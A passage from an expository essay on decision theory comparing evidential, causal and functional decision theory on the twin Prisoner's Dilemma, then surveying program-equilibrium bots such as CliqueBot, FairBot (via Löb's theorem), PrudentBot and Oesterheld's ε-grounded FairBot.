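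Now suppose Bob is a stranger to Alice, with p = r = 0.5. Her causal values are still 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, as in the middle row of the table. Her evidential values are now also 1.5 and 3, so EDT gives her options the same values with a stranger as CDT gives them with a near-twin.

The textbook also gives a formula for CDT that looks more like EDT's. It replaces p with Alice's credence that Bob would cooperate if she were to cooperate, and r with her credence that he would cooperate if she were to defect. She is sure that she cannot affect him, so both of these credences equal c and the difference between them is 0. Alice can hold this opinion and also have d = 0.8 without contradicting herself. Huttegger says more generally, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, that the two theories are incompatible whenever an agent's causal and evidential beliefs differ.

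Whether the correlation is a credence is therefore a separate question from whether it should guide choice. An evidentialist cannot persuade Lewis to cooperate by showing that d is large, because he would defect even if d were 1. A good argument for defecting also does not show that the correlation is something other than a credence.

### What a choice is for

The causalist holds that the aim of choosing is to bring about good outcomes, and that EDT aims at receiving good news. One of the textbook's arguments for this position, which goes back to Nozick, carries over from Newcomb's problem to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a guard has seen Bob's choice and has agreed to signal to Alice which act would be better for her. The guard will signal "defect" whatever Bob chose, so Alice can follow this advice without looking at the signal, or even without a guard. If she cooperates, she goes against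 what she knows a better-informed friend would tell her. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential reasoner would pay the predictor £500 to keep the contents of the closed box secret, because once she knew them she would take both boxes, and she expects people who take both to find the closed one empty.

Evidentialists point out that among near-twins, players who cooperate mostly get 3 and players who defect mostly get 1. The causalist answers that most of the defectors had partners who defected, so 3 was never available to them. The textbook compares the players to people facing two buttons marked "dark" and "blonde". Anyone who presses the button matching their hair colour gets a million if they are blonde and a thousand if they are dark. Almost everyone who presses "blonde" leaves rich, but a dark-haired person would be foolish to press it. The comparison is less damaging to EDT than it looks,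 because people know their own hair colour. For a dark-haired person, pressing "blonde" is no evidence of being blonde, so an evidential reasoner would press "dark" too, whereas Alice doesn't know what Bob will do, and her choice is evidence about it.

### Common causes

Alice's choice can be evidence about Bob's without affecting it if something else influenced both. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene caused both the desire to smoke and cancer, which would have made smoking a symptom of the risk and no part of its cause. The textbook imagines a smoker who believes this story. Smoking is worth 1 to her, and getting cancer costs her 10. She puts her chance of cancer at 80% if she smokes and at 20% if she doesn't. By EDT's formula smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −2, so she should give up. Yet by her own account giving up would deprive her of a pleasure and leave her risk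 exactly as it was. (Evidentialists have a reply, the tickle defence, on which the smoker's desire already tells her whatever smoking would.)

Suppose the common cause is a school. Alice knows that it trained both her and Bob, and that it was equally likely to be strict or lax. Graduates of a strict school cooperate 90% of the time and graduates of a lax one 10% of the time, each deciding independently. If Alice cooperates, she and Bob probably both went to a strict school.

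| What Alice knows | p | r | Cooperating (3p) | Defecting (1 + 4r) | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that they share a school | 0.82 | 0.18 | 2.46 | 1.72 | cooperate |
| It was the strict school | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 4.60 | defect |
| It was the lax school | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.40 | defect |

Once Alice knows the school, her choice gives her no further evidence about Bob. An evidential reasoner in her position cooperates while she doesn't know the school, even though she knows that learning it would make her defect, whichever school it was. A causalist thinks this shows what is wrong with cooperating, because the school set the odds on Bob's choice years ago and nothing Alice does now can change which school it was. The evidentialist will answer that Alice has to act on what she knows, and she doesn't know the school. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) dispute that a common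 cause favours the causalist, and argue that a common cause behind the choice and the prediction in Newcomb's problem supports taking only one box.

The school example suits near-twins better than perfect ones. Its graduates still decide independently, so Alice can learn the cause and still be unsure what either of them will do. Perfect twins run the same deterministic procedure on the same inputs, so anyone who knew enough about that common cause would know both choices.

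### The game theorist's complaint

Many game theorists think the case for cooperating with a twin is a blunder. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) recalls that his mother used to answer bad behavior with "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" He agreed that this would be bad, but told himself, "I am not everybody; I am just me." If his behavior had no effect on anyone else's, he couldn't see why it mattered what would happen if it did. He finds the same error in Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow. Binmore calls the version about similar players the fallacy of the twins. A player commits it when she reasons that both will choose alike and therefore picks the better of the two matching outcomes, because she is treating the other player's choice as if it were hers to make.

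Another form of the complaint is that ruling out the two mixed outcomes makes the choice easy but replaces the problem the game was meant to pose. Van Basshuysen (2017), in *Book review*, attributes this kind of complaint to the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who holds that the argument from symmetry "effectively changes the structure of the game".

Some writers treat the players' independence as part of the definition of a game in which both choose at once. In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno expresses their view as the condition that a player must consider the same acts of her opponent possible whichever act she supposes herself to perform. He then describes a player who violates this condition. She is sure that both will cooperate, but when she supposes that she defects, she believes that the other defects too. Her beliefs are coherent, and given those beliefs, cooperating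 is her best choice.

Bonanno counts a choice as rational if it is optimal given the chooser's preferences and beliefs. This standard is permissive enough to include the people who sold their homes to publicize the preacher Harold Camping's prediction that the Rapture would come on May 21, 2011. So Bonanno's argument shows that a critic needs something beyond logical coherence to condemn a belief in correlation, but not that the belief is reasonable. The obvious candidate is the absence of any causal influence between the players, but evidentialists never claimed there was any, and Alice's choice can be evidence about Bob's even though she cannot affect him.

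The structural complaint doesn't apply to near-twins. An evidential reasoner with p = 0.9 and r = 0.1 gives some credence to both mixed outcomes and still cooperates. Against a perfect twin she gives them none, but she can still perform either act. If a game theorist says that perfect twins are therefore playing a different game, the evidentialist can agree to call it something else, since two people in separate rooms still have to choose. And if only the matching outcomes remain, the payoff is 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, which is an argument for cooperating. Lewis can't easily use the complaint, because he held that perfect twins do face a prisoner's dilemma and should defect in it.

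### Is every prisoner's dilemma a Newcomb problem?

Some philosophers who agree with much of Lewis's account dispute his claim that the two problems are one. In 1985 Jordan Howard Sobel objected that two prisoners can be nearly certain of choosing alike without facing a Newcomb problem. Suppose Alice is 99% sure that she will cooperate and, on separate grounds, 99% sure that Bob will. She is then about 98% sure that they will match. But p and r are both 0.99, so under Table B even an evidential reasoner expects 2.97 from cooperating and 4.96 from defecting. EDT and CDT therefore both recommend defecting, and don't conflict as they do in Newcomb's problem. Sobel allowed that psychological twins do face a Newcomb problem, because their similar thinking makes each choice evidence of the other.

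Badici accepts the example but denies that it refutes Lewis. He argues that the predictor's reliability corresponds to how similarly the two prisoners reason, and that Sobel's prisoners can expect to make the same choice without reasoning alike. Lewis had also said that a case without any conflict might still count as a version of Newcomb's problem, so part of the dispute is over whether the definition requires the conflict. Sobel later added, in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, that the identification also fails in the other direction, because only some Newcomb problems are prisoner's dilemmas. These include cases where the predictor has preferences of her own and both parties would rather see one box taken and predicted than two.

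Bermúdez made a more sweeping objection in 2013. He argued that for a prisoner's dilemma to be a Newcomb problem, Alice must be highly confident that Bob's choice simulates hers. But then she cannot take seriously the outcomes in which only one of them cooperates, so she cannot believe that she is in a prisoner's dilemma. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, calls the argument unsound. Badici replies that Lewis needs only some process from which one could predict Alice's choice, however badly, and that Bob's choice is such a process. At a reliability just above 0.5005, Alice can take all four outcomes seriously.

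Bermúdez later objected that a prisoner faces another player, while Newcomb's agent faces something more like a feature of the environment. The predictor, he argues, in effect knows what the agent will do, makes no real choice, and has no preferences over the outcomes. Badici replies that a reliable predictor can still be wrong, could have predicted otherwise, and prefers to be right. That preference gives the predictor a stake in the outcome, but it differs from the preference of a prisoner, who wants the other prisoner to cooperate whatever he does himself.

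Accepting the identification does not commit anyone to Lewis's advice. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already described the dilemma as a "symmetricized" Newcomb problem, but he thought that extending predictability to both players offered a way out. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, accepts Lewis's identification but uses game theory to advise taking both boxes if the problem arises once and one box if it recurs indefinitely. In a repeated game, however, a player has a causal reason to cooperate, because their choice can affect what the other does later, and twins who meet only once lack that reason.

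## The view that dependence either holds or does not

Causal decision theorists let Alice hold Bob's choice fixed because nothing she does can causally affect it. Defenders of timeless and functional decision theory agree that she can't causally affect it, but think she is wrong about what stays fixed. If she and Bob run the same procedure on the same inputs, that procedure has a single output, which determines both choices. On this view, the dependence between their choices is a fact about their procedures. Alice may be unsure what the shared output is, or whether Bob runs her procedure, but the dependence itself is not a degree of belief.

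### Two calculators and one unknown answer

Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory in 2010, seven years before the paper on FDT. His argument starts with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Both are about to display the product of 678 and 987 at the same moment, too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor and is satisfied that they work, but has not done the multiplication. A trustworthy source says that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. The observer can reasonably give each number a credence of 0.5 and still be almost certain that the two displays will match.

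These credences break a rule of causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. Under the rule, two events that don't affect each other are independent once all their common causes are known. The calculators' common causes include the factory that made them, and the inspection has revealed everything those causes contributed. Under the rule, the displays are therefore independent, and each of the four combinations, two of which are mismatches, has a credence of 0.25. A ticket paying $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 would then be worth $25. Yudkowsky points out that a sensible person would not pay ten cents for it.

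In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, where the calculators are on Mars and Venus, Yudkowsky concludes that uncertainty about the output of a known computation "appears to need cause-like nodes". The graph gets a single node for the product, with an arrow to each display. The credences of 0.5 belong to that node, and the displays match because both depend on it. Yudkowsky means that uncertainty about the product behaves as uncertainty about a common cause would, not that the number physically acts on the machines. Looking at a third calculator would therefore settle what both displays will show.

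Two machines can share a node only if they perform the same operation on the same numbers. Multiplication has a single output only once its inputs are fixed, as in 678 × 987. Perfect twins therefore need the same inputs as well as the same procedure.

The next step is to treat a decision as another unknown output. Alice represents her choice as a node in the graph, whose value is the output of a computation she has not finished. If Bob runs the same computation, an arrow goes from that node to his act. To evaluate cooperating, she sets the node to "cooperate" and follows the arrows. Setting a node is a kind of surgery on the graph, because it deletes whatever would normally determine the node's value.

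*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives a reason for using surgery instead of ordinary deduction. Suppose an agent knows that it always takes its best option, and that one of its options is worth 7. If it then supposes that it takes another option, worth 6, it can validly infer that this option is worth at least 7, which is false. Surgery prevents the inference because the agent no longer asks why it would have made that choice.

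It also matters what the agent imagines changing. *Decision theory*, a comparison of several such theories, describes an agent that imagines its own "innards" being different. This agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor would have seen different innards when it scanned the agent's brain. But changing Alice's innards would leave Bob's unchanged, so this agent would still defect against a twin built before the change. If Alice instead imagines a different output from the computation they both run, what happens in both rooms changes.

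### The formula and the twin case

FDT keeps this idea and states it in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose "do" operator performs the surgery. After do(X = a), the variable X has the value a, everything downstream of X changes to match, and everything else stays as it was. Yudkowsky and Soares define CDT and FDT as follows:

- CDT: choose the act a that maximizes E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
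- FDT: choose the act a that maximizes E(V | do(F = a))

V is the payoff, E is its expected value, and x is what the agent has observed. F is the variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of its own decision function, FDT(P, G, x). P is the agent's probability distribution, which covers the outputs of mathematical functions as well as physical facts, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The definition refers to itself, since the agent's model contains a variable for what the agent will conclude from that model. This is harmless because the agent needs only a name for the output, not its value in advance.

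For a perfect twin, Alice's graph has arrows from F to her own act and to Bob's, and from both acts to her payoff. She reasons in four steps:

1. She sets F to "cooperate". Both acts become cooperation, and she gets $1,000,000 under Table A or 3 under Table B.
2. She sets F to "defect". Both acts become defection, and she gets $1,000 or 1.
3. She compares the two results and finds the first better.
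4. Her function therefore outputs "cooperate", and she cooperates. Bob's does the same.

Under FDT, her credence about F's value plays no part, since she overwrites it each time. Under CDT, she would instead intervene on her act, which cuts the arrow from F to her act and leaves unchanged her prior credence c that Bob cooperates. Under EDT, she supposes, without intervening, that she has learned of her own cooperation. She infers that F must be "cooperate", and then that Bob cooperates. EDT and FDT thus give the same values for a perfect twin, although only the evidential reasoner has to derive them from p = 1 and r = 0.

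The causalist will object that defecting still dominates, since it earns more whatever Bob does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison changes Alice's act while holding fixed the output of the function that produces it. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum remains 7336. They add that every decision theory has its own notion of dominance, depending on what it allows an agent to hold fixed. If they are right, the dominance argument cannot decide between CDT and FDT, because it presupposes CDT's view of what to hold fixed. FDT's notion of dominance likewise presupposes FDT's view, so it is not an independent argument for cooperating.

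### Which parts are probabilities

FDT does use probabilities. Before deciding, Alice can give some credence to each possible output of her function, and she can be unsure whether Bob will carry out the output correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares work through a similar case, Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Setting the output to "one box" gives an expected $990,000, and "two boxes" gives $11,000. They write that errors weaken the interdependence without eliminating it. In their model, though, the weakening comes from a separate variable for the prediction's accuracy, and the arrow from the function to the prediction remains.

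Mistakes by a twin work the same way. Suppose Bob runs Alice's function, but 10% of the time his hand slips and he does the opposite of what it outputs. Then he cooperates with probability 0.9 if Alice sets F to "cooperate" and 0.1 if she sets it to "defect". Under Table B, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. These values are the same as for the Alice who learned that one training algorithm had produced both programs, but here the 0.9 and 0.1 come from how often Bob's hand slips.

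Alice may also be unsure whether Bob runs her function. Her model can include a variable for this, so that Bob's act depends on F only if he runs the function. Her credence that he does is an ordinary probability about where her function is computed.

The formula contains no probability for the dependence itself. Alice must already have the graph G as an input, and she reads from it that if Bob runs the function, his output would differ if the function's did. Subjunctive dependence does not require a shared history. Two calculators on Earth share much of their history, but Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two at opposite ends of the universe, one built by humans and one by aliens who discovered arithmetic on their own. Their displays would still agree. In Spohn's account, by contrast, the dependence between players comes from past causal contact. Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as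 a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who writes down what a calculator shows would have written something else if the output had been different.

When Alice is certain that both players will cooperate, her credences are the same whether Bob is her twin or a stranger who always cooperates, but her graphs differ. If Bob is her twin, setting F to "defect" also changes his act, so she gets 1. If he is the stranger, F has no arrow to his act, so she gets 5 by defecting. She therefore cooperates with the twin and exploits the stranger, without needing a credence conditional on something she is certain won't happen.

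Evidentialists sometimes avoid the undefined r by allowing a small chance of a slip. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with a case in which an agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she would then need a $1,000 check-up. If she is nearly sure that she will take the $1, taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had struck, so an evidential reasoner takes the $1. An agent using FDT sets the output to "$100", leaves the chance of a ray unchanged, and takes the $100. The same difficulty arises with twins, because a slip by Alice alone would not be evidence that Bob defects.

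A correlation can also be perfect without any dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard that termites may have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, it is certain that the house is sound if she pays and that it has termites if she refuses, so an evidential reasoner pays. Under FDT she refuses, because the arrival of the letter depends on her decision function but the presence of termites does not. An evidentialist treats this correlation the same way as the one between perfect twins. FDT distinguishes the two cases by the dependencies in its graph, so it needs the right graph to do this correctly.

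### A credence that the tie holds

Jim Buhler expresses the uncertainty about whether Bob is a twin in a short formula. In an appendix to an essay on cooperation between similar agents, he treats "decision-entanglement" as a yes-or-no matter. For a particular decision, Alice's and Bob's choices are either tied together or not, whatever anyone thinks. Alice, who Buhler assumes follows EDT, has a credence α that they are tied and a credence Γ that Bob cooperates if they are not. If they are not tied, her choice is no evidence about his.

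If Alice cooperates, Bob cooperates either because they are tied or because they are not tied and he happens to cooperate. If she defects, only the second possibility remains. So:

- p = α + (1 − α)Γ
- r = (1 − α)Γ

Subtracting the second line from the first gives d = α, so Alice's credence in a full tie equals the difference that her cooperation makes to her expectations of Bob. Replacing α with d in the second line gives r = (1 − d)Γ, so Γ = r/(1 − d) if d is less than 1.

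The derivation also works in reverse. If p is at least as large as r, and the other agent is not a perfect twin, then d is at least 0 and less than 1, so it can serve as a credence α. Because p cannot exceed 1, r cannot exceed 1 − d, so Γ is also between 0 and 1. Every such pair of conditional credences therefore corresponds to exactly one pair of values for α and Γ. For a perfect twin, α = 1 and Γ can take any value, because the case without a tie has no weight.

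To find when Alice should cooperate under Table B, put these expressions into the values of the two acts. Cooperating is worth 3p, or 3α + 3(1 − α)Γ. Defecting is worth 1 + 4r, or 1 + 4(1 − α)Γ. Cooperating is better when

3α − (1 − α)Γ > 1.

Solving for α gives α > (1 + Γ)/(3 + Γ). The threshold is one third if an untied Bob would certainly defect, and rises to one half if he would certainly cooperate. The table below applies the condition to the credences Alice formed while studying Bob's program.

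| What Alice has noticed | p | r | α | Γ | 3α − (1 − α)Γ | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | defect |
| Similar loops | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.62 | defect |
| Same training | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.30 | cooperate |
| Bob's exceptions | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.84 | cooperate |

The choices are the same, since only the description has changed. The last row shows that the new description can be natural. A 20% chance of an exception removes a fifth of the ties that Alice expected, so α falls from 0.80 to 0.64. Γ also falls, because an exception always ends in defection.

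Under Table A, Γ has no effect, and Alice should cooperate whenever α exceeds 0.001. Buhler found that Γ also has no effect in a version of Table B that pays 4 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, where the threshold is one third. The explanation, which Treutlein suggested to him, is that each payoff in these games is the sum of one amount that depends only on the player's own act and another that depends only on the other player's. Defecting therefore earns a player the same extra amount whether the other cooperates or defects, so it doesn't matter how an untied Bob would behave. Under Table B itself, Alice does need a value for Γ, and Buhler leaves open how she should arrive at one.

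### Partial ties and uncertain ties

Buhler remarks in a footnote that an intermediate credence in a full tie is mathematically equivalent to belief in a partial one, so the model can ignore partial ties. The derivation confirms this for a single choice. In one case, Bob is Alice's exact twin with probability 0.8 and otherwise a stranger who tosses a coin. In another, he is certainly an imperfect copy, who on each occasion has an 80% chance of following her procedure and otherwise tosses a coin. In both cases p = 0.9 and r = 0.1, and the players' choices have the same joint probabilities once Alice has settled how likely she is to cooperate, so neither her decision nor its outcome is evidence for one description over the other.

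The descriptions do differ on other questions, such as whether Alice should investigate Bob before she plays. If Bob is either a twin or a stranger, she would benefit from knowing which. She would cooperate with a twin and get 3, or defect against a stranger, who tosses a coin, and get 3 on average. Without the information she can expect only 2.7, so under Table B she should be willing to give up as much as 0.3 for it (assuming that her inquiries don't change what Bob does). If Bob is certainly an imperfect copy, and nobody can know in advance when he will follow her procedure, she has no such information to get.

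If a twin matched on every decision, a series of separate decisions would also tell the two cases apart. The chance of ten matches in a row would be about 80% if Bob is either a twin or a stranger, and about 35% if he is an imperfect copy. But Buhler defines the tie for one decision at a time, and allows that agents tied on one decision may not be tied on others. If the tie can vary in this way, a yes-or-no tie can produce the same pattern of matches as a partial tie over any number of decisions.

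The equivalence fails for negative correlation. If p is smaller than r, then d is negative, and a credence cannot be negative. This happens if, for example, Bob runs Alice's program and then does the opposite of what it outputs. His choice depends on the program as completely as a twin's does, but p = 0 and r = 1. An FDT graph can represent this with an arrow and a rule that reverses the output. Buhler's model would need a third possibility, an opposite tie with its own credence, and then p and r would no longer determine the credences. Alice could have d = 0 because she thinks Bob is a stranger, or because she thinks he is equally likely to be her twin or her opposite. So d measures credence in a tie only if the tie makes the players match.

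### Whether the tie matters or only the belief in it

Buhler thinks two agents' choices are tied only if they have compatible decision theories, reach their beliefs by linked methods, and have seen compatible evidence. Oesterheld, in a comment on the proposal, doubts that the last two requirements are needed. He imagines that Alice and Bob reach exactly the same beliefs by completely different methods and from completely different evidence, and then apply the same decision algorithm. Both also believe that they share the same beliefs and algorithm. Oesterheld thinks they should cooperate, and that what they should do depends only on what they believe. He grants that in practice two agents will seldom arrive at such beliefs unless their methods and evidence are similar.

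Buhler replies with a case in which Bob always cooperates. Alice may cooperate because she believes that her choice and his are tied. But Bob would still cooperate if she defected, so her belief is false and she misses the higher payoff by acting on it. Buhler argues that two players do not create a tie just by believing in one. He accepts that Alice should perhaps cooperate *given* her belief, but objects that the belief has no basis in how she and Bob would actually behave.

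The example shows that α can be high without a tie, as an evidentialist would readily agree, but it does not refute Oesterheld's case. Oesterheld's Bob has Alice's beliefs and runs her algorithm, so her beliefs about him are true, whereas a program that always cooperates does neither. The remaining dispute is about which change to imagine. Both players would act differently if their shared algorithm gave a different output for the beliefs they both hold, but only Alice would if she came to hold different beliefs. FDT favours the first change, because the agent supposes a different output for fixed inputs, however those inputs arose. On that reading, the players in Oesterheld's example are tied, and Buhler's requirements about methods and evidence are reasons for thinking that the inputs match rather than part of the tie.

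Buhler holds that a causal reasoner and his perfect copy are tied, since both must defect, although neither gives the tie any weight when choosing. This follows from his notion of dependence, and a purely evidential notion obscures it.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

If Alice's function in fact outputs "cooperate", then under FDT she can evaluate defecting only by supposing a mathematical falsehood. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on FDT for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to assign probabilities under such a supposition.

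Mathematicians do suppose falsehoods when they prove a claim by deriving a contradiction from its denial. But they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. If Alice reasoned like that, she could conclude that if her function output "defect", Bob would defect, and also that he would cooperate. Schwarz also doubts that Alice's revised credences would still be probabilities. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which together with the definition of her function implies that it outputs "cooperate", yet she now gives that consequence a credence of 0. Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that derives expected-utility reasoning from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, but Schwarz points out that the theorem requires coherent credences.

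Schwarz's last worry is about how much the supposition changes. A claim about what a function outputs is not tied to a particular time or place. If Alice supposes that her function gives a different answer to this problem, it is unclear whether she may hold fixed its answers to other problems. If she may not, she might choose an act here because a different act would be useful somewhere else. Schwarz also thinks that too much changes even when the problem is the same. He imagines someone whose life would be miserable if he had children, but whose father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would probably not exist, so by FDT he should have children and be miserable. Defenders of FDT reply that a causal reasoner who avoids this misery had a father who reasoned differently, and that he would probably never have been born if his father had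 reasoned as he does.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. FDT also requires Alice to know only how a few things, such as Bob's choice, would change with the output of her function, not to reason about every mathematical impossibility.

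The comparison with mathematicians helps less than it seems to. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so a mathematician can use ordinary conditional credences to reason about what follows if it is false. Alice can do the same while she is unsure of her own output, but then she is reasoning as an evidentialist. Some functional decision theorists would welcome a version of FDT in which the agent conditions on its function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that no definition of conditional probability works for mathematical sentences known to be false. Soares and Fallenstein had tried to formalize reasoning about such sentences with both graphs and proof search, and FDT is defined using graphs.

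A graph answers the worry about contradictions, because Alice changes the value of F and follows the arrows without asking what else the false supposition implies. But she needs some other way to determine which arrows the graph should have. For causal graphs, Pearl explained how to infer the arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has done this for subjunctive dependence, and that this is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

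Schwarz suggests that Alice could avoid supposing something impossible by supposing that she is *the kind of agent* who defects in this problem. This is an ordinary possibility, since such agents exist. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which an agent imagines using a different decision function. They find that the difficulty returns, because the agent must also imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts the new one instead. With a twin, Alice would have to suppose that Bob is the other kind of agent too. She can do so by holding fixed that they are twins, but that stipulation then links their decisions, as the arrow did before.

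Schwarz originally called FDT's advice to twins "insane". He later withdrew the word for this case, but still holds that twins should defect. His separate objection to the missing account is weakest for perfect twins, because they run one procedure on one set of inputs by definition, which leaves no doubt about where the arrows go. If Bob's program differs from Alice's by a few lines, nothing in the definition of FDT determines whether he computes her function. Sylvester Kollin's argument about approximate copies rests on this difficulty. A credence α that the tie holds is then a credence in something the theory has not yet defined.

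## Cooperation by proof or simulation, without probabilities

Game theorists have studied a setting in which Alice and Bob each submit a program to play for them. Each program receives the other's source code as input, then cooperates or defects. In this setting, the players can often avoid the question of whether two slightly different programs compute the same function. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs, one per player, in which no player gains by switching to another program. Some of these programs cooperate with each other without estimating p, r or d.

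### Matching the code

The oldest such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. McAfee published it in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and Rubinstein and Tennenholtz later rediscovered it. If both players submit it under Table B, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Bob submits any other program, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1, so he has no reason to switch.

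*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique. CliqueBot is stricter than FDT about what counts as a twin, because under FDT two differently written programs can compute the same function. As Oesterheld told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview from February 2026, one extra space is enough to end the cooperation. A harmless rewording also ends it. If Alice writes "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" and Bob writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", both programs defect. Alice could add a list of other acceptable programs, but she would have to work out in advance which ones belong on it.

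### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work out which programs to cooperate with. Their FairBot, which goes back to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, searches for a proof that the other program cooperates with it, then cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express claims about programs because programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers. As long as these axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

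Two FairBots seem stuck in a circle, since each needs a proof about the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, determines which one occurs. According to the theorem, a formal system that can prove *if S is provable, then S is true*, for some statement S, can also prove S.

This is less trivial than it sounds, because a system usually cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable. If arithmetic could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed no consistent system of this kind can do.

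Now let Alice and Bob submit FairBots that they wrote separately. Let A be the statement that Alice's program cooperates with Bob's, and B the statement that Bob's cooperates with Alice's. The proof has five steps:

1. Bob's code guarantees that if A is provable, then B is true. Alice's code guarantees that if B is provable, then A is true.
2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. Any proof of "A and B" also yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
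4. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. The argument doesn't require the two programs' texts to match, so they can be written in different languages. They can even use different formal systems if both systems can carry out the argument. An unlimited search might never end, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that both programs still cooperate if each checks only proofs up to some length, as long as that limit is high enough.

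The result depends on which proof the programs look for. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic. If each program defected when it found a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperated, the same five steps would end in mutual defection. Spohn's players needed a shared belief to select the good equilibrium, whereas here the programmers select it by choosing which proof the programs search for.

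Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell proposed a variant that is closer to how twins reason. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's. The proof is immediate against an exact copy, because both sides of the implication describe the same output. Such a proof is the counterpart of the credence p = 1. The variant has no counterpart of r, because its rule doesn't depend on what the other program would do if the variant defected.

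### PrudentBot and the stranger who always cooperates

FairBot doesn't consider this either, so it cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally. Under Table B it gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue that decency doesn't require this cooperation, using the example of a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. In that sense it "cooperates", yet nobody feels obliged to infect their friends in return.

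Proofs, like credences, can fail to distinguish a twin from a stranger who always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues consider programs that choose based only on what they can prove about how the opponent treats them. They show that any such program that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with the unconditional cooperator. If the program provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates in return, so the program has the same information about both opponents.

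Their PrudentBot avoids this by also checking how its opponent treats DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. For the second proof, PrudentBot needs an extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot if it found a false proof that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano arithmetic alone cannot rule out such a proof.

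Oesterheld considers this test something of a hack. Alice wants to know whether Bob's program would still cooperate if hers defected. PrudentBot instead checks how Bob's program treats a different program, DefectBot, which is an ordinary fact about code and involves no logical counterfactual. But the two questions can have different answers. If Bob submits a program that defects only against DefectBot and cooperates with everything else, PrudentBot cooperates with it and misses the 5 it would get by defecting.

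### Simulating the other player

Proofs may be infeasible if the other program is a large neural network, whose code reveals little about what it will do. Alice's program could run Bob's instead and copy the result. But if Bob's program does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever acts.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a small random element. His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's move.

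Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program with ε = 0.05. Alice's program has a 5% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise, it simulates Bob's program, which also has a 5% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise simulates Alice's, and so on. The chain has about a 60% chance of continuing past the tenth program and about a 0.6% chance of continuing past the hundredth. Its average length is 20 programs, and the chance that it never ends is zero. It can end only when a program cooperates without running a simulation. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that result, so the program Alice submitted cooperates too. Bob's program goes through a separate chain with the same result.

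Oesterheld likens this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the repetition happens within a single game. The method is slow when ε is small, because the average chain has 1/ε programs. When Filan objected that this was wasteful, Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognize the pattern and skip most of the calls.

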